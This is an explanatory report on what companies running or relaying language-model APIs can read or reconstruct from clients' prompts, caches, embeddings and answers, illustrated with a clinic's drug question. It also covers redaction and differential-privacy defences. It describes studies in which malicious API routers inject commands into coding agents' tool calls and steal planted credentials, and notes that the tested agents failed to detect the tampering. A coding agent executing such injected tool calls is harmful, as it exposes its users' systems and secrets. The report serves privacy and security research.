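# What a malicious cloud provider can recover from the inputs, embeddings and outputs of a language-model API

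## What the company running the model can see

A large language model is a program that extends a passage of text by repeatedly computing which word or piece of a word is likely to come next and adding one to the passage. The strongest models need more computing power than most of their users own, so companies run them on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), an address where a customer's software sends text and receives text back. The *client* is the person or program that sends a request and wants its content to stay private. The *provider* is whoever runs the machines or the service that processes the request.

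In ordinary use, the provider can read everything the client sends. Much of the technical research concerns clients who send something else, such as a prompt with the names removed, a list of numbers computed from the text, or an encrypted request. Researchers use *inversion* to mean reconstructing the original text from something computed from it.

Suppose that a clinic's software sends a hosted model this question about a patient:

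> Can a woman of 62 with Parkinson's disease take metoclopramide?

Metoclopramide is a drug against nausea. It can worsen the symptoms of Parkinson's, so a good answer advises against it.

### From the question to the answer

Applications usually add standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the results of any database lookups to the user's question. OpenAI's guide to prompt caching lists all of these as parts of one prompt. If the clinic's software fetches the patient's record to give the model context, the company running the model receives the record too.

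TLS, the encryption behind every "https" address, hides the request in transit from the clinic's internet company and anyone else on the line. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* specifies TLS 1.2 or higher for data in transit and AES-256, a standard cipher, for stored data. TLS protection ends at the service, where a machine has to decrypt the request. For its US and European regional addresses, OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to make sure that decryption happens inside the chosen region, so a subcontractor may handle the readable question before OpenAI's own servers do.

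The server then cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in the model's fixed vocabulary. Anyone who has the vocabulary can turn the numbers back into text.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model processes text. Each token number picks out one row of a large table, and that row is a list of numbers representing the token. The lists then pass through the model's layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and another operation transforms each list separately. A token's list at a given layer is called its *activation*, or hidden state. A person cannot read an activation, but it depends on the words in the text. After a few layers, the activation for "disease" also carries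 information about "Parkinson's" and the rest of the sentence up to that point.

Attention works with three more lists per token, called the query, the key and the value. The model compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far and uses the resulting scores to weight their values. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the server saves them in the *KV cache*. At each step, the model computes the query, key and value of only the newest token and appends the key and value to the cache, which grows in proportion to the length of the text (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Ask in the Crowd*).

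This cache can outlive the request because a later request that begins with the same text can reuse it. For its newer models, OpenAI sets a default minimum lifetime of 30 minutes, and its data policy allows encrypted keys and values to stay on the machines that ran the model for up to 24 hours. Microsoft gives the same 24-hour maximum for its Azure cloud. OpenAI points out that the cache stores keys and values, not the tokens themselves, but in *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) reconstructed users' inputs from the cache with the help of the model's weights, the learned numbers that define the model. They also report that production systems almost always leave the cache in plaintext because encrypting gigabytes of data would slow the service. Where a provider does encrypt its cache, as OpenAI says it may, the encryption protects against someone who steals a disk, but the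 provider's own system still has to decrypt the cache to use it.

After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into *next-token probabilities*. The server picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The clinic normally receives only the words, but the provider's machines have computed the full list of probabilities at every step. They also hold the finished answer in readable form before TLS encrypts it. An answer such as "No, avoid it in Parkinson's disease" reveals the diagnosis by itself.

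### Who the black box is black for

Encrypting the connection does not stop the cloud service from seeing the raw prompt, according to *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (2026). Its table of what a cloud service can observe under different arrangements has identical rows for ordinary service with and without encrypted transport.

Papers often call these services black boxes, a term that describes the client's view. Liu and colleagues use it to mean that users cannot see a model's parameters or internal calculations, and they note in the same passage that the provider receives users' prompts verbatim. On the provider's side, Lin and colleagues assume a server that can access the model and observe its inputs and outputs, and Luo and colleagues note that the company serving a closed model has its weights.

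An attack that needs the model's activations and weights is more realistic for the provider, which already has both, than for an outsider with an API key, who can't get them.

### Four companies, four views

Up to four companies may handle the clinic's data, although this report has so far treated "the provider" as one. They do not all see the same things.

**The model company** trains the model and often runs it too. If the clinic calls OpenAI directly, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-detection logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company ordinarily deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for enforcing its usage policy and meeting legal duties. For its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, it keeps this data for at least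 30 days by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse only shows up across many requests, and that automated systems review the retained data.

**The cloud host** rents out the computers that run the model. If a clinic uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon Web Services (AWS) may be able to read its prompts and answers, but Anthropic cannot. Under the rules in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and answers for Fable 5.2 for up to 30 days and may have people review them, while Anthropic does not receive them. Model companies also have no access to the accounts in which AWS runs their models, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS has changed its data-sharing terms before. An earlier version of its retention page required customers of certain models to accept a setting that let AWS share their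 data with the model company, but the page now describes that setting as a legacy option under which no sharing takes place. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré) also distinguishes the cloud host from the operator of the physical data center, which may be a different firm in a different country.

**The intermediary** resells access to many models through one account. Its servers receive each request, choose a destination and pass it on. OpenRouter, one such service, stores no prompts or responses by default, except for some models and for suspected child abuse material. Its systems still process the text to screen requests in transit and to categorize a small sample of prompts. It also records each request's length and timing. An intermediary never holds activations or the KV cache, but it has little use for them because it already has the prompt and the response. Researchers who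 tested 428 intermediaries caught some misusing this access.

**The vector-database operator** is involved when the clinic wants the model to search its old notes. The clinic's software sends each passage to an embedding model, which returns a *text embedding*, a single list of numbers for the whole passage, built so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. (The rows that a language model looks up for individual tokens are also called embeddings.) The database stores the lists and finds the ones closest to that of a new question. Whoever computes the embedding has to see the passage, but the database operator in principle does not. In practice, the text is often stored with the numbers. The sample records in Pinecone's *Data modeling* include the original passage in a field next to the vector, and the guide recommends storing either the text or a link to it. Some Pinecone indexes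 accept raw text and compute the vectors themselves. The operator would need inversion to recover the text only if the clinic left it out of the database.

A client can trust machines other than its own computer. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) defines a "trusted local environment" that can include, for example, a bank's servers through which its customers reach a model. A gateway that a hospital group runs for its clinics would also count.

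### Promises about storage

Much of what these companies publish is about how long they keep data rather than whether they can read it. The strictest common offer is zero data retention. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request and that its staff cannot review them, apart from images flagged as possible child abuse material. Automated safety systems still evaluate each interaction, so software can read the text while the request is being processed.

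OpenRouter does not count a model host's in-memory cache of prompts as retention, so a customer who asks for zero-retention routing can still be sent to a host that caches prompts. A clinic in the United States can also sign OpenAI's healthcare addendum, which, with certain account settings, allows it to process protected health information even where OpenAI retains the data. The addendum creates legal duties, but it does not make the clinic's questions any less readable to OpenAI.

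These commitments are worth having, and a large company that broke them would take a serious legal and commercial risk. But Biderman and colleagues are right that such promises rest on trust, since a client cannot check from outside whether a provider deleted a log. They propose using an *enclave* instead, a hardware-protected area designed to stop the machine's operator from reading its contents.

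### Curious providers and malicious ones

Most studies of private inference assume an *honest-but-curious* provider, which performs the service correctly but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. A *malicious* provider may also alter the service, misuse the data or break its promises. For example, it might log requests it said it would delete, sell them, swap in a cheaper model, or change the answers.

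*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual justification for the milder assumption that the provider will not tamper. A cloud company depends on its customers' trust, and the discovery of any tampering would destroy that trust. The paper explicitly excludes a fully malicious cloud from its analysis.

The argument is reasonable for a well-known company and for tampering that a customer could notice. It is weaker for a small reseller with no reputation to lose. It also doesn't rule out the provider secretly reading the data, which changes no answers and leaves no trace on the client's side. An honest-but-curious provider can copy whatever it receives and spend months trying to invert it.

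An attack that works for an honest-but-curious provider also works for a malicious one, which can do everything the former can. But a defence that withstands a provider that follows the rules may fail against one that ignores them, and Ganesh and colleagues note that the two kinds of provider call for different mechanisms.

### When a provider needs inversion

The provider can read the clinic's plain question directly, so it has no need for inversion. Inversion starts to matter in two situations, the first being when the client deliberately withholds the text. The clinic might run the model's first layers on its own computer and send only the activations to the provider's server, which is called *split inference*. In the simplest version, according to the exposure table in *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models*, the cloud sees hidden states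 but not the raw prompt. The clinic might instead replace sensitive words with placeholders and restore them when the answer comes back. According to *PromptGraph* (2026), an honest-but-curious service then has the cleaned prompt, its own response and public knowledge of how the cleaning works, but not the list that links placeholders to real values.

In the other situation, the party never received the text and holds only something derived from it. This could be a database operator who has only the vectors, or a thief who has copied the database. Elaasar and Lopes (2026) study such an attacker in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*. The attacker has the stored embeddings, knows which model produced them and can send that model other texts, as any paying customer of a commercial embedding API can, but has no access to the model's internals. This case is realistic because some organizations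 keep only the embeddings so that they hold less personal data.

A provider that cannot read a user's input may still be able to read the model's output. *Privacy-Preserving Language Model Inference with Instance Obfuscation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *input privacy*, which keeps the submitted text from the provider, from *decision privacy*, which keeps the model's prediction or answer from it, and formally defines the latter. Its example is an online service that names a disease from a patient's description of the symptoms. Even if the patient disguises the description perfectly, the service still returns the name of the disease in plain text, which its operator can read. Protecting only the answer is also not enough, because the operator may be able to make a good guess at the diagnosis from a readable list of symptoms.

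### Scoring a reconstruction

Inversion rarely gives back the text perfectly, so studies need a way to say how close it came. Suppose an attacker who holds only an embedding of the clinic's question produces this:

> Can a man of 67 with Parkinson's disease take metoclopramide?

*Exact match* is the share of texts that the attacker reconstructs completely, under the study's stated matching rule. Elaasar and Lopes, for instance, ignore capital letters and surrounding spaces. This reconstruction gets two words wrong, so it counts as a failure.

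*Token accuracy* is the share of positions where the reconstructed token is correct. If each word counts as one token, the attacker got 8 of 10 right, or 80%.

*BLEU*, which comes from machine translation, checks how many of the reconstruction's word sequences also occur in the original. Here 8 of the 10 single words do, 5 of the 9 pairs, 3 of the 8 triples and 2 of the 7 runs of four. For a reconstruction as long as the original, the score is the geometric mean of the four fractions:

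(8/10 × 5/9 × 3/8 × 2/7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

or 47 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Two wrong words cost a lot, because each one breaks every sequence that runs through it. (Many studies pool the counts over a whole test set instead of scoring sentence by sentence.)

*ROUGE-L* is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that series has eight words. Dividing by the length of the reconstruction or of the original gives 8/10, and the two results combine into a score of 80.

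None of the four measures takes any account of which words are wrong. The table applies them to this reconstruction and to two others.

| Reconstruction | Exact match | Token accuracy | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Reveals Parkinson's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a man of 67 with Parkinson's disease take metoclopramide? | No | 80% | 47 | 80 | Yes |
| Can a woman of 62 with heart disease take metoclopramide? | No | 90% | 66 | 90 | No |
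| Is metoclopramide safe for a woman with Parkinson's? | No | 0% | 0 | 44 | Yes |

The version that loses the diagnosis has the best scores. The last version reveals the diagnosis completely, even though it has no word in its original position and shares no run of three words with the question. The fact that the clinic wanted to protect can therefore be fully exposed when the exact-match rate is zero, and lost when the overlap score is high.

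Elaasar and Lopes also report BERTScore, which tolerates paraphrase because it uses a language model to compare words in context. They caution that it does not directly measure the recovery of sensitive entities, numbers or personal attributes, and they did not measure this separately.

*PromptGraph* separates the recovery of hidden values from *attribute inference*, in which the attacker works out a sensitive fact from the clues that remain. If the clinic blanks out "Parkinson's disease" but leaves in that the patient takes levodopa, a standard Parkinson's drug, the provider can infer the diagnosis without any inversion. Overlap scores do not apply to attribute inference, so the relevant measure is how often the guess is right, compared with how often it would have been right without the prompt.

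## Readable prompts: a test of 428 API routers

The clinic may know very little about the intermediary, usually called an *API router* or relay, that carries its questions. Routers are useful because a single account covers many models and the router can switch to another host when one fails. Some routers also sell at a discount or in countries where the model company does not sell. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic study of what malicious routers do with the traffic they carry.

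### Why the router has the text

A client that uses a router sends its requests to the router's address instead of the model company's, so its TLS connection ends at the router. The router decrypts each request and opens a second encrypted connection to the destination. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the whole exchange exists in plaintext inside the router while it handles the request, so the operator does not have to break any encryption. They also note that this kind of proxy is supposed to work that way.

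A request may also pass through several routers. Suppose a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. The reseller gets access from a larger aggregator, which goes through OpenRouter, which sends the request to the company running the model. All four can read the request and the answer, but the developer chose only the reseller and cannot see the others, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed account of the study.

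Much of this traffic comes from *agents*, programs that let a model act on a computer. The model returns a *tool call*, a structured instruction to do something such as run a command or install a software package. The agent carries it out and sends back the result. If the clinic's developer uses a coding agent, its requests may contain source code, other files and perhaps the password to the patient database. A router can copy all of that. It can also change a tool call on its way to the agent, and the agent cannot reliably detect the change because no major model company signs its tool calls in a form the agent could check.

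### The test

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers through Taobao, Xianyu (a Chinese second-hand marketplace) and Shopify shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They opened an account on each router and used it to run a coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what malicious code can damage. The agent worked on realistic programming tasks and executed every tool call the router returned, while the sandbox recorded network connections, file changes and unexpected processes.

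To find out whether anyone was collecting secrets, the researchers planted *canary credentials*, login keys that they monitored and that nobody else had any reason to use. Some were AWS keys, and another controlled less than $50 worth of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The keys passed through the routers in the agent's traffic, so if one was later used, somebody had taken it from that traffic.

| What the researchers observed | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
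|---|---|---|
| Malicious code inserted into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Insertion hidden behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Planted AWS credential used afterwards | 0 | 17 |
| Planted Ethereum key drained | 0 | 1 |

The first row counts only routers that replaced a tool call with a command or package under an attacker's control, not those that rewrote it harmlessly. The two routers in the second row are the most worrying for anyone who hopes to vet a router by trying it out, because one worked normally through a long run of early requests and the other acted only in certain sessions where the agent was running commands without asking a person first. The researchers may have missed other routers whose triggers their tasks never set off.

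They also ran two experiments on how a router with no bad intentions can end up exposing its users. In one, they leaked an OpenAI key of their own on Chinese forums and in chat groups. In the other, they set up poorly secured relay servers as decoys. Strangers found both and began to send traffic through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens, including 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which 99 credentials were readable. In 401 of those sessions the agent was running commands without approval. The people at the other end had presumably bought access from someone else, and they had no way to see that a research team had become part of the route. (The team kept only totals and scrambled identifiers.)

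### How far the counts reach

Nine routers out of 428 is 2.1%, but this doesn't estimate the share of malicious routers worldwide because the sample wasn't random. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, most of the free ones ran one of two open-source templates, and the study left out enterprise and invitation-only services. The study's general definition of a router covers Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, but it sampled only the commodity market. Its results support the claim that some cheap or free intermediaries expose their users to misuse, but they are not evidence of misconduct by large cloud companies.

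The comparison between paid and free routers is weaker than the table makes it look. Nobody used a planted AWS key after it had passed through a paid router. But suppose that paid routers were exactly as bad as the free ones, where this happened in 17 cases out of 400, or 4.25%. The chance of seeing no case among 28 would still be

(1 − 0.0425)^28 ≈ 0.30

so a clean result would turn up almost a third of the time. The single paid router that injected code is one in 28, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%, even if the sample had been random. Paying for a router may well be safer, but these numbers cannot show it.

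In some of the 17 cases of credential use, the thief could have been someone further along the chain or an intruder on the operator's server, so the cases don't necessarily show 17 dishonest operators. A later test found such intrusions. Who the thief was affects who is to blame, but not the result for the client.

The counts are surely too low in another respect, because a canary reveals a thief only when the thief uses it. An operator who saved and sold every prompt but never used a key would have passed the test. The clinic's question about metoclopramide contains nothing that would reveal that someone had read it.

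### Other routers, other tests

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They mostly chose services with English-language sites that took credit cards or PayPal, a different part of the market from Taobao. They screened 3,332 responses to harmless coding and setup requests and confirmed no injected code.

This is consistent with the earlier study. If 2.1% of relays injected code, a sample of 20 would contain none about 65% of the time. The tests also differed. Wu and colleagues sent single requests with no planted credentials and did not execute the responses, so they could have missed misconduct that starts only in longer sessions or when there is something to steal. They warn against pooling the two sets of rates. They also did not study whether relays store conversations, because a relay can keep everything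 and still return correct answers.

Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had disabled them, and five reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. At one relay where the researchers could check the balance, they were billed for the extra tokens. The relays might have added hidden instructions to the prompts or simply reported false counts, and the client can't tell which.

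Some relays appear to swap in a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, identified 17 widely used services. On a medical benchmark, "Gemini 2.5" bought through such a service scored 37%, while the official version scored about 84%. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reports those figures in an account of the Chinese market for resold access, where Claude can cost as little as a tenth of the official price. Qian's explanations for the low prices include free trial credit, shared subscriptions and stolen credit cards. Operators may also make their real profit from the logs, since recorded sessions with a strong model are useful for training other models. Some Chinese developers say that this happens, and operators have both the data and a clear incentive to sell it, but Qian notes that nobody has verified whether they harvest and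 sell logs systematically.

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after a router tampers with a response. In the lab, they fed 400 altered responses to four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Without extra protection, none of the agents blocked the attacks at any of the four levels of subtlety. The experiment did not measure how many routers are malicious, but it means that a client who picks a malicious one should not expect the agent to notice.

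A router can also accidentally leak information about one customer's prompts to another. When a new prompt begins with the same text as a recent one and the model company reuses the recent prompt's KV cache, the company reports how many tokens it reused. Model companies keep different customers' caches separate, but a router often sends everyone's requests under one account, so the model company treats them as a single customer. Somebody who sends the router a copy of a confidential document can learn from the reported count whether another customer has recently sent it too.

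In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) checked five open-source routers connected to OpenAI and Anthropic. None gave each customer separate credentials by default, and all five leaked in this way when customers shared credentials. On OpenRouter, they found the leak for 12 of 28 model listings, which together carried about a third of the traffic studied. They used only their own accounts and made-up texts.

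Confirming a guess is much easier than reading an unknown prompt. The guessed text has to match exactly from the first token and usually has to meet a minimum length. On one live route, the researchers did extend a known beginning by eight steps, recovering 16 bits of planted text, or about two typed letters. A hospital's standard instructions would be at more risk than the details of one patient's case. Separating customers' private text while still sharing the public parts of the cache would raise costs by an estimated 1.7% to 2.5%.

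### Stolen prompts at established hosts

In November 2026 the security company Dragos published a much larger canary test. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the researchers sent two million prompts with planted tokens to widely used AI services over several months. Each prompt contained a web address that appeared nowhere else and fake AWS keys tied to an empty account, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). A login with one of the keys could therefore be traced to a particular prompt.

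Dragos found that intruders had stolen data from at least three companies that run models for others. None of the three knew until the researchers told them. *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), a German summary, dates the earliest theft to mid-July. In the largest case, thieves took a couple of hundred keys in late October. Some of the keys came from requests that the company had rejected before any model ran, so the thieves must have been reading requests as they came in. They often tried the keys within hours.

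In two of the three cases, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention setting. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," said Moore, quoted in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). The setting limits what a thief can later find on the disks, but an intruder who watches requests arrive sees the text before it is stored.

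A breached provider is neither honest-but-curious nor malicious. It may have followed its own rules and still exposed its customers' prompts.

Dragos also found people reading prompts without a break-in. One marketplace passes each request to the cheapest seller, and sellers could read and keep customers' prompts just by turning on their request logs. The sellers Dragos traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to the researchers' test servers. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), the Chinese edition of the English summary, describes this case and adds that Dragos did not name the marketplace. It also covers a Chinese AI laboratory whose systems extracted web addresses from more than half the prompts sent to its model, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention.

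MiniMax, a Chinese model company, gave an innocent explanation for similar behaviour on its own systems. It said that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some requests, logged them and automatically visited some of them. It has since switched this off on the affected routes and deleted the addresses, and it says it found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties in the requests it checked. An automated visit to a link is much less intrusive than a person reading a patient's question, but some links open a private document for anyone who has them, and some of these requests were labelled zero-retention. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told its customers to treat any secrets they had sent to three of those models as leaked.

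OpenRouter removed three providers and took the zero-retention label off 125 *endpoints*, each of which is one provider's service for one model. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) states that some of these labels were removed only as a precaution and that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company plans to run similar canary tests continuously. Before this, customers who asked for zero retention were relying on providers' own statements to OpenRouter, or at least on checks that had missed these problems.

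### What a promise covers

The large model companies publish much more detailed terms than a seller on Taobao, but their commitments to delete API data, usually within 30 days, or to keep none of it are still promises about conduct. A canary cannot confirm that a company has kept these promises, because it can reveal a stored copy only if somebody uses the secret.

In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) examined the policies, help pages and developer documentation of 30 AI products from 18 companies in October 2026. They listed every setting that lets a user, administrator or developer limit what happens to data. They added a category for settings about human review only after finding such settings in the documents. They did not test whether the settings work as described.

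A technical limit is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's good behaviour. If the clinic runs an open-weight model on its own computer, no outside provider gets the question. Dragos's cheapest example of a complete machine for this costs $6,950, and the company thinks only the most sensitive work justifies the expense for most teams. Xie and colleagues propose a less drastic limit for routers, in which the part that handles the text runs inside an enclave.

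Some arrangements, such as Claude on Amazon's Bedrock, fall in between. Anthropic can't read or leak prompts that never reach it, whatever its policy, but the customer has only Amazon's description of the system as evidence that they don't.

A court can also override a provider's promise to delete data. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and its lawyers wanted ChatGPT's records as evidence. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its commitments to users, but it had to comply. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and API customers without a zero-retention agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or the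 education version.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, and it went back to its normal deletion schedule. It still had to keep the conversations it had already set aside. In a related dispute, the court ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers suing it 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

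Deleted conversations could survive in this dispute without anyone acting in bad faith. Zero-retention customers escaped preservation because OpenAI had no stored copies of their prompts. This is an advantage over deletion after 30 days, although zero retention did not protect the customers whose prompts were stolen on arrival in the Dragos cases.

### What readable text gives away

A provider that reads a prompt may also learn things that the client did not write. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, measured how well language models could make such inferences. In one example, a commenter mentions always getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn" at an intersection on the way to work. The comment does not name a city, but GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, which is closely associated with this unusual way of turning at a junction.

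The researchers collected the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked several language models to guess eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, place of residence and place of birth. GPT-4, the best model, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time and had the right answer among its top three guesses about 95% of the time. The researchers estimated that the models cost about a hundredth as much as human investigators and worked 240 times as fast.

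The 85% score measures how often GPT-4 agreed with human labellers, who had first read the Reddit profiles and noted the attributes they could determine. It covers only those attributes, so it is not the share of Reddit users whose private details GPT-4 could work out. The score also combines attributes that a blind guess often gets right, such as sex, with ones it almost never does, such as home town.

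Researchers have moved from guessing people's attributes to identifying them. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du and colleagues (2025) had four cooperating agents collect a pseudonymous user's posts and build a profile from them, without a human reading the text. Early in 2026, Tianshi Li applied ordinary models with web search to interviews that an AI model had conducted and Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li reports linking 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to particular publications, in some cases closely enough to identify the scientist.

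Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Among other tests, they used language models to match accounts on the technology forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. In their best result, the method found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method, which did not use a language model, found almost none at that precision.

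These researchers studied forum posts and interviews, not prompts taken from an API, so their percentages do not apply to the clinic. In some ways a provider has better material. People tell an assistant about symptoms, debts and quarrels that they would not post on a forum, and the provider can connect months of requests from one account. It often has the customer's name and credit card number too, so it doesn't need to work out who they are. But a clinic's account mixes questions about hundreds of patients, and the provider would first have to work out which questions concern the same patient. Short retention makes profiling harder, because a profile needs more text than one request usually contains.

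Qian notes that a router gives the user some anonymity towards the model company, which sees the proxy's address instead of the user's. The router still sees which customer sent each request. The text of a prompt can also identify the user, even without a name, address or account number. For example, mentioning a hook turn suggests that the user drives in Melbourne.

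## Disguised prompts: redaction, word noise and decoy queries

A client that doesn't want the provider to read its prompt can disguise it by removing the sensitive words, changing words at random, or sending the real question in a batch with fake ones. All three methods can work with an ordinary API because the provider still receives text.

### Taking words out

*LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) compares eight ways of protecting prompts. It tests them on 1,300 prompts generated from templates, with 4,014 sensitive items marked. Some prompts contain personal details, some contain passwords and keys, and some contain a company's private code. A fourth group describes people indirectly, for example as a finance chief whose wife works for a competitor.

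The redaction tool runs on the client's computer. It looks for names, email addresses, keys and similar items, and replaces each one it finds with a placeholder. A repeated item always gets the same placeholder, so the model can still link sentences about the same person.

The researchers also tried two additions. In one, a small model on the client's computer rewrites the prompt to make identifying descriptions vaguer. In the other, a small local model answers the easy requests itself, so the provider never receives them. The table gives the share of marked items that reached the provider, whole or in part.

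| Technique | Personal details | Passwords and keys | Indirect descriptions | Private code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | 15.3% | 31.8% | 95.0% | 58.5% |
| Redaction and rewriting | 13.9% | 31.6% | 94.1% | 55.8% |
| Redaction and word noise | 17.6% | 30.3% | 95.0% | 51.7% |
| Local answers only | 6.3% | 24.2% | 46.8% | 59.9% |
| Local answers, redaction and rewriting | 0.6% | 6.4% | 43.6% | 31.3% |

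The local model did more than the disguise to lower the bottom row's figure to 0.6%. It kept 472 of the 500 prompts with personal details, so the provider received only 28. Dividing the bottom row by the one above it gives a rough leak rate for the requests the provider received: about 10% of personal details, 26% of passwords and keys, 52% of code items and 93% of indirect descriptions. The study has no figures on how good the local model's answers were.

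The detector caught every email address and phone number but missed 12% of personal names and 26% of organization names. It also missed 80% of employee numbers at first, but missed none after the researchers added a pattern for the number format. A clinic could add a similar pattern for its patient numbers.

The clinic's question about metoclopramide contains no name or number of this kind, so a standard detector would probably leave it unchanged. The clinic could also redact diagnoses, but then the model would have to work out whether a woman with "condition 1" can take the drug. Even ordinary redaction made answers worse. When a small language model compared answers to the original and redacted prompts, it picked the answer to the original about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the answers were equally good.

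### When the context is enough

A redacted text can still contain clues like the hook turn in the Melbourne comment. Agyemang and colleagues had a small model judge whether 20 of the indirect descriptions still identified their subject. It labeled 19 as identifying after redaction and all 20 after rewriting. The model was given the correct answers, so this test measures whether the clues survived, not whether a stranger could have used them to identify the subject.

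Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested that harder task in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*. They started with 1,250 interviews from the collection that Tianshi Li had used before, and kept the 53 that an AI agent with web search had traced to a particular person or a small group. They then ran these interviews through Presidio, Microsoft's widely used redaction tool, and had agents try to trace them again. Depending on the model, the agents still identified 26 to 40 of the 53.

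Rewriting by a language model worked better. An earlier method of this kind reduced the count to 10 to 12, and the researchers' own method reduced it to between 0 and 7. Their method looks for details that could identify the speaker and replaces them with vaguer wording, which removes about a quarter of the information an analyst might want. The 53 interviews were the easy targets, about 4% of the collection, so the counts don't measure the risk for an ordinary text. The method uses a language model with web access to find the risky details. That suits someone who wants to publish interviews, but a clinic that used a hosted model for this step would be showing its original text to another provider.

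### Noise with a guarantee

Redaction only works if the client knows which words are sensitive. Random changes to all kinds of words avoid this problem, and they can come with a mathematical guarantee called *differential privacy*. The original version protects people in a database by adding enough randomness to published results that one person's record makes little difference. A client that distrusts the provider has to add the randomness itself before it sends anything, which is *local differential privacy*. Let M be the random procedure, x and x′ any two inputs, and z any output:

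Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = z]

Whatever the provider receives, no input is more than e^ε times as likely as any other to have produced it. ε is the *privacy budget*, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. Suppose the provider initially thinks a patient is equally likely to have Parkinson's or arthritis. What it receives can make it at most 73% sure of either if ε = 1, and at most 98% sure if ε = 4.

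This definition is very strict for language. "Parkinson's" has to be nearly as hard to tell from "Tuesday" as from "dementia", which takes so much noise that little meaning survives. *Metric* differential privacy therefore lets the bound grow with the distance d between the two inputs:

Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) = z]

Words with similar meanings usually have a small distance between them and are hard to tell apart, but the provider may still learn that the word was some kind of disease. The strength of the guarantee depends on how a system measures distance, so ε = 3 in one system may be much weaker than ε = 3 in another.

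Budgets also add up over a text. Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* that a budget of 3 per word comes to 3n for n words. For the clinic's ten words the total is 30, which gives a bound of e^30, or about ten trillion. Each single word still has its own bound of e^3, or about 20, but the bound for the whole question is so loose that it guarantees almost nothing.

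### How many words change

The word noise in *LLM-Redactor* replaces each eligible word with a similar one with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^ε)

At ε = 4, e^ε is about 54.6, so p = 1/55.6, or 1.8%. At ε = 1 it is 1/3.72, or 27%.

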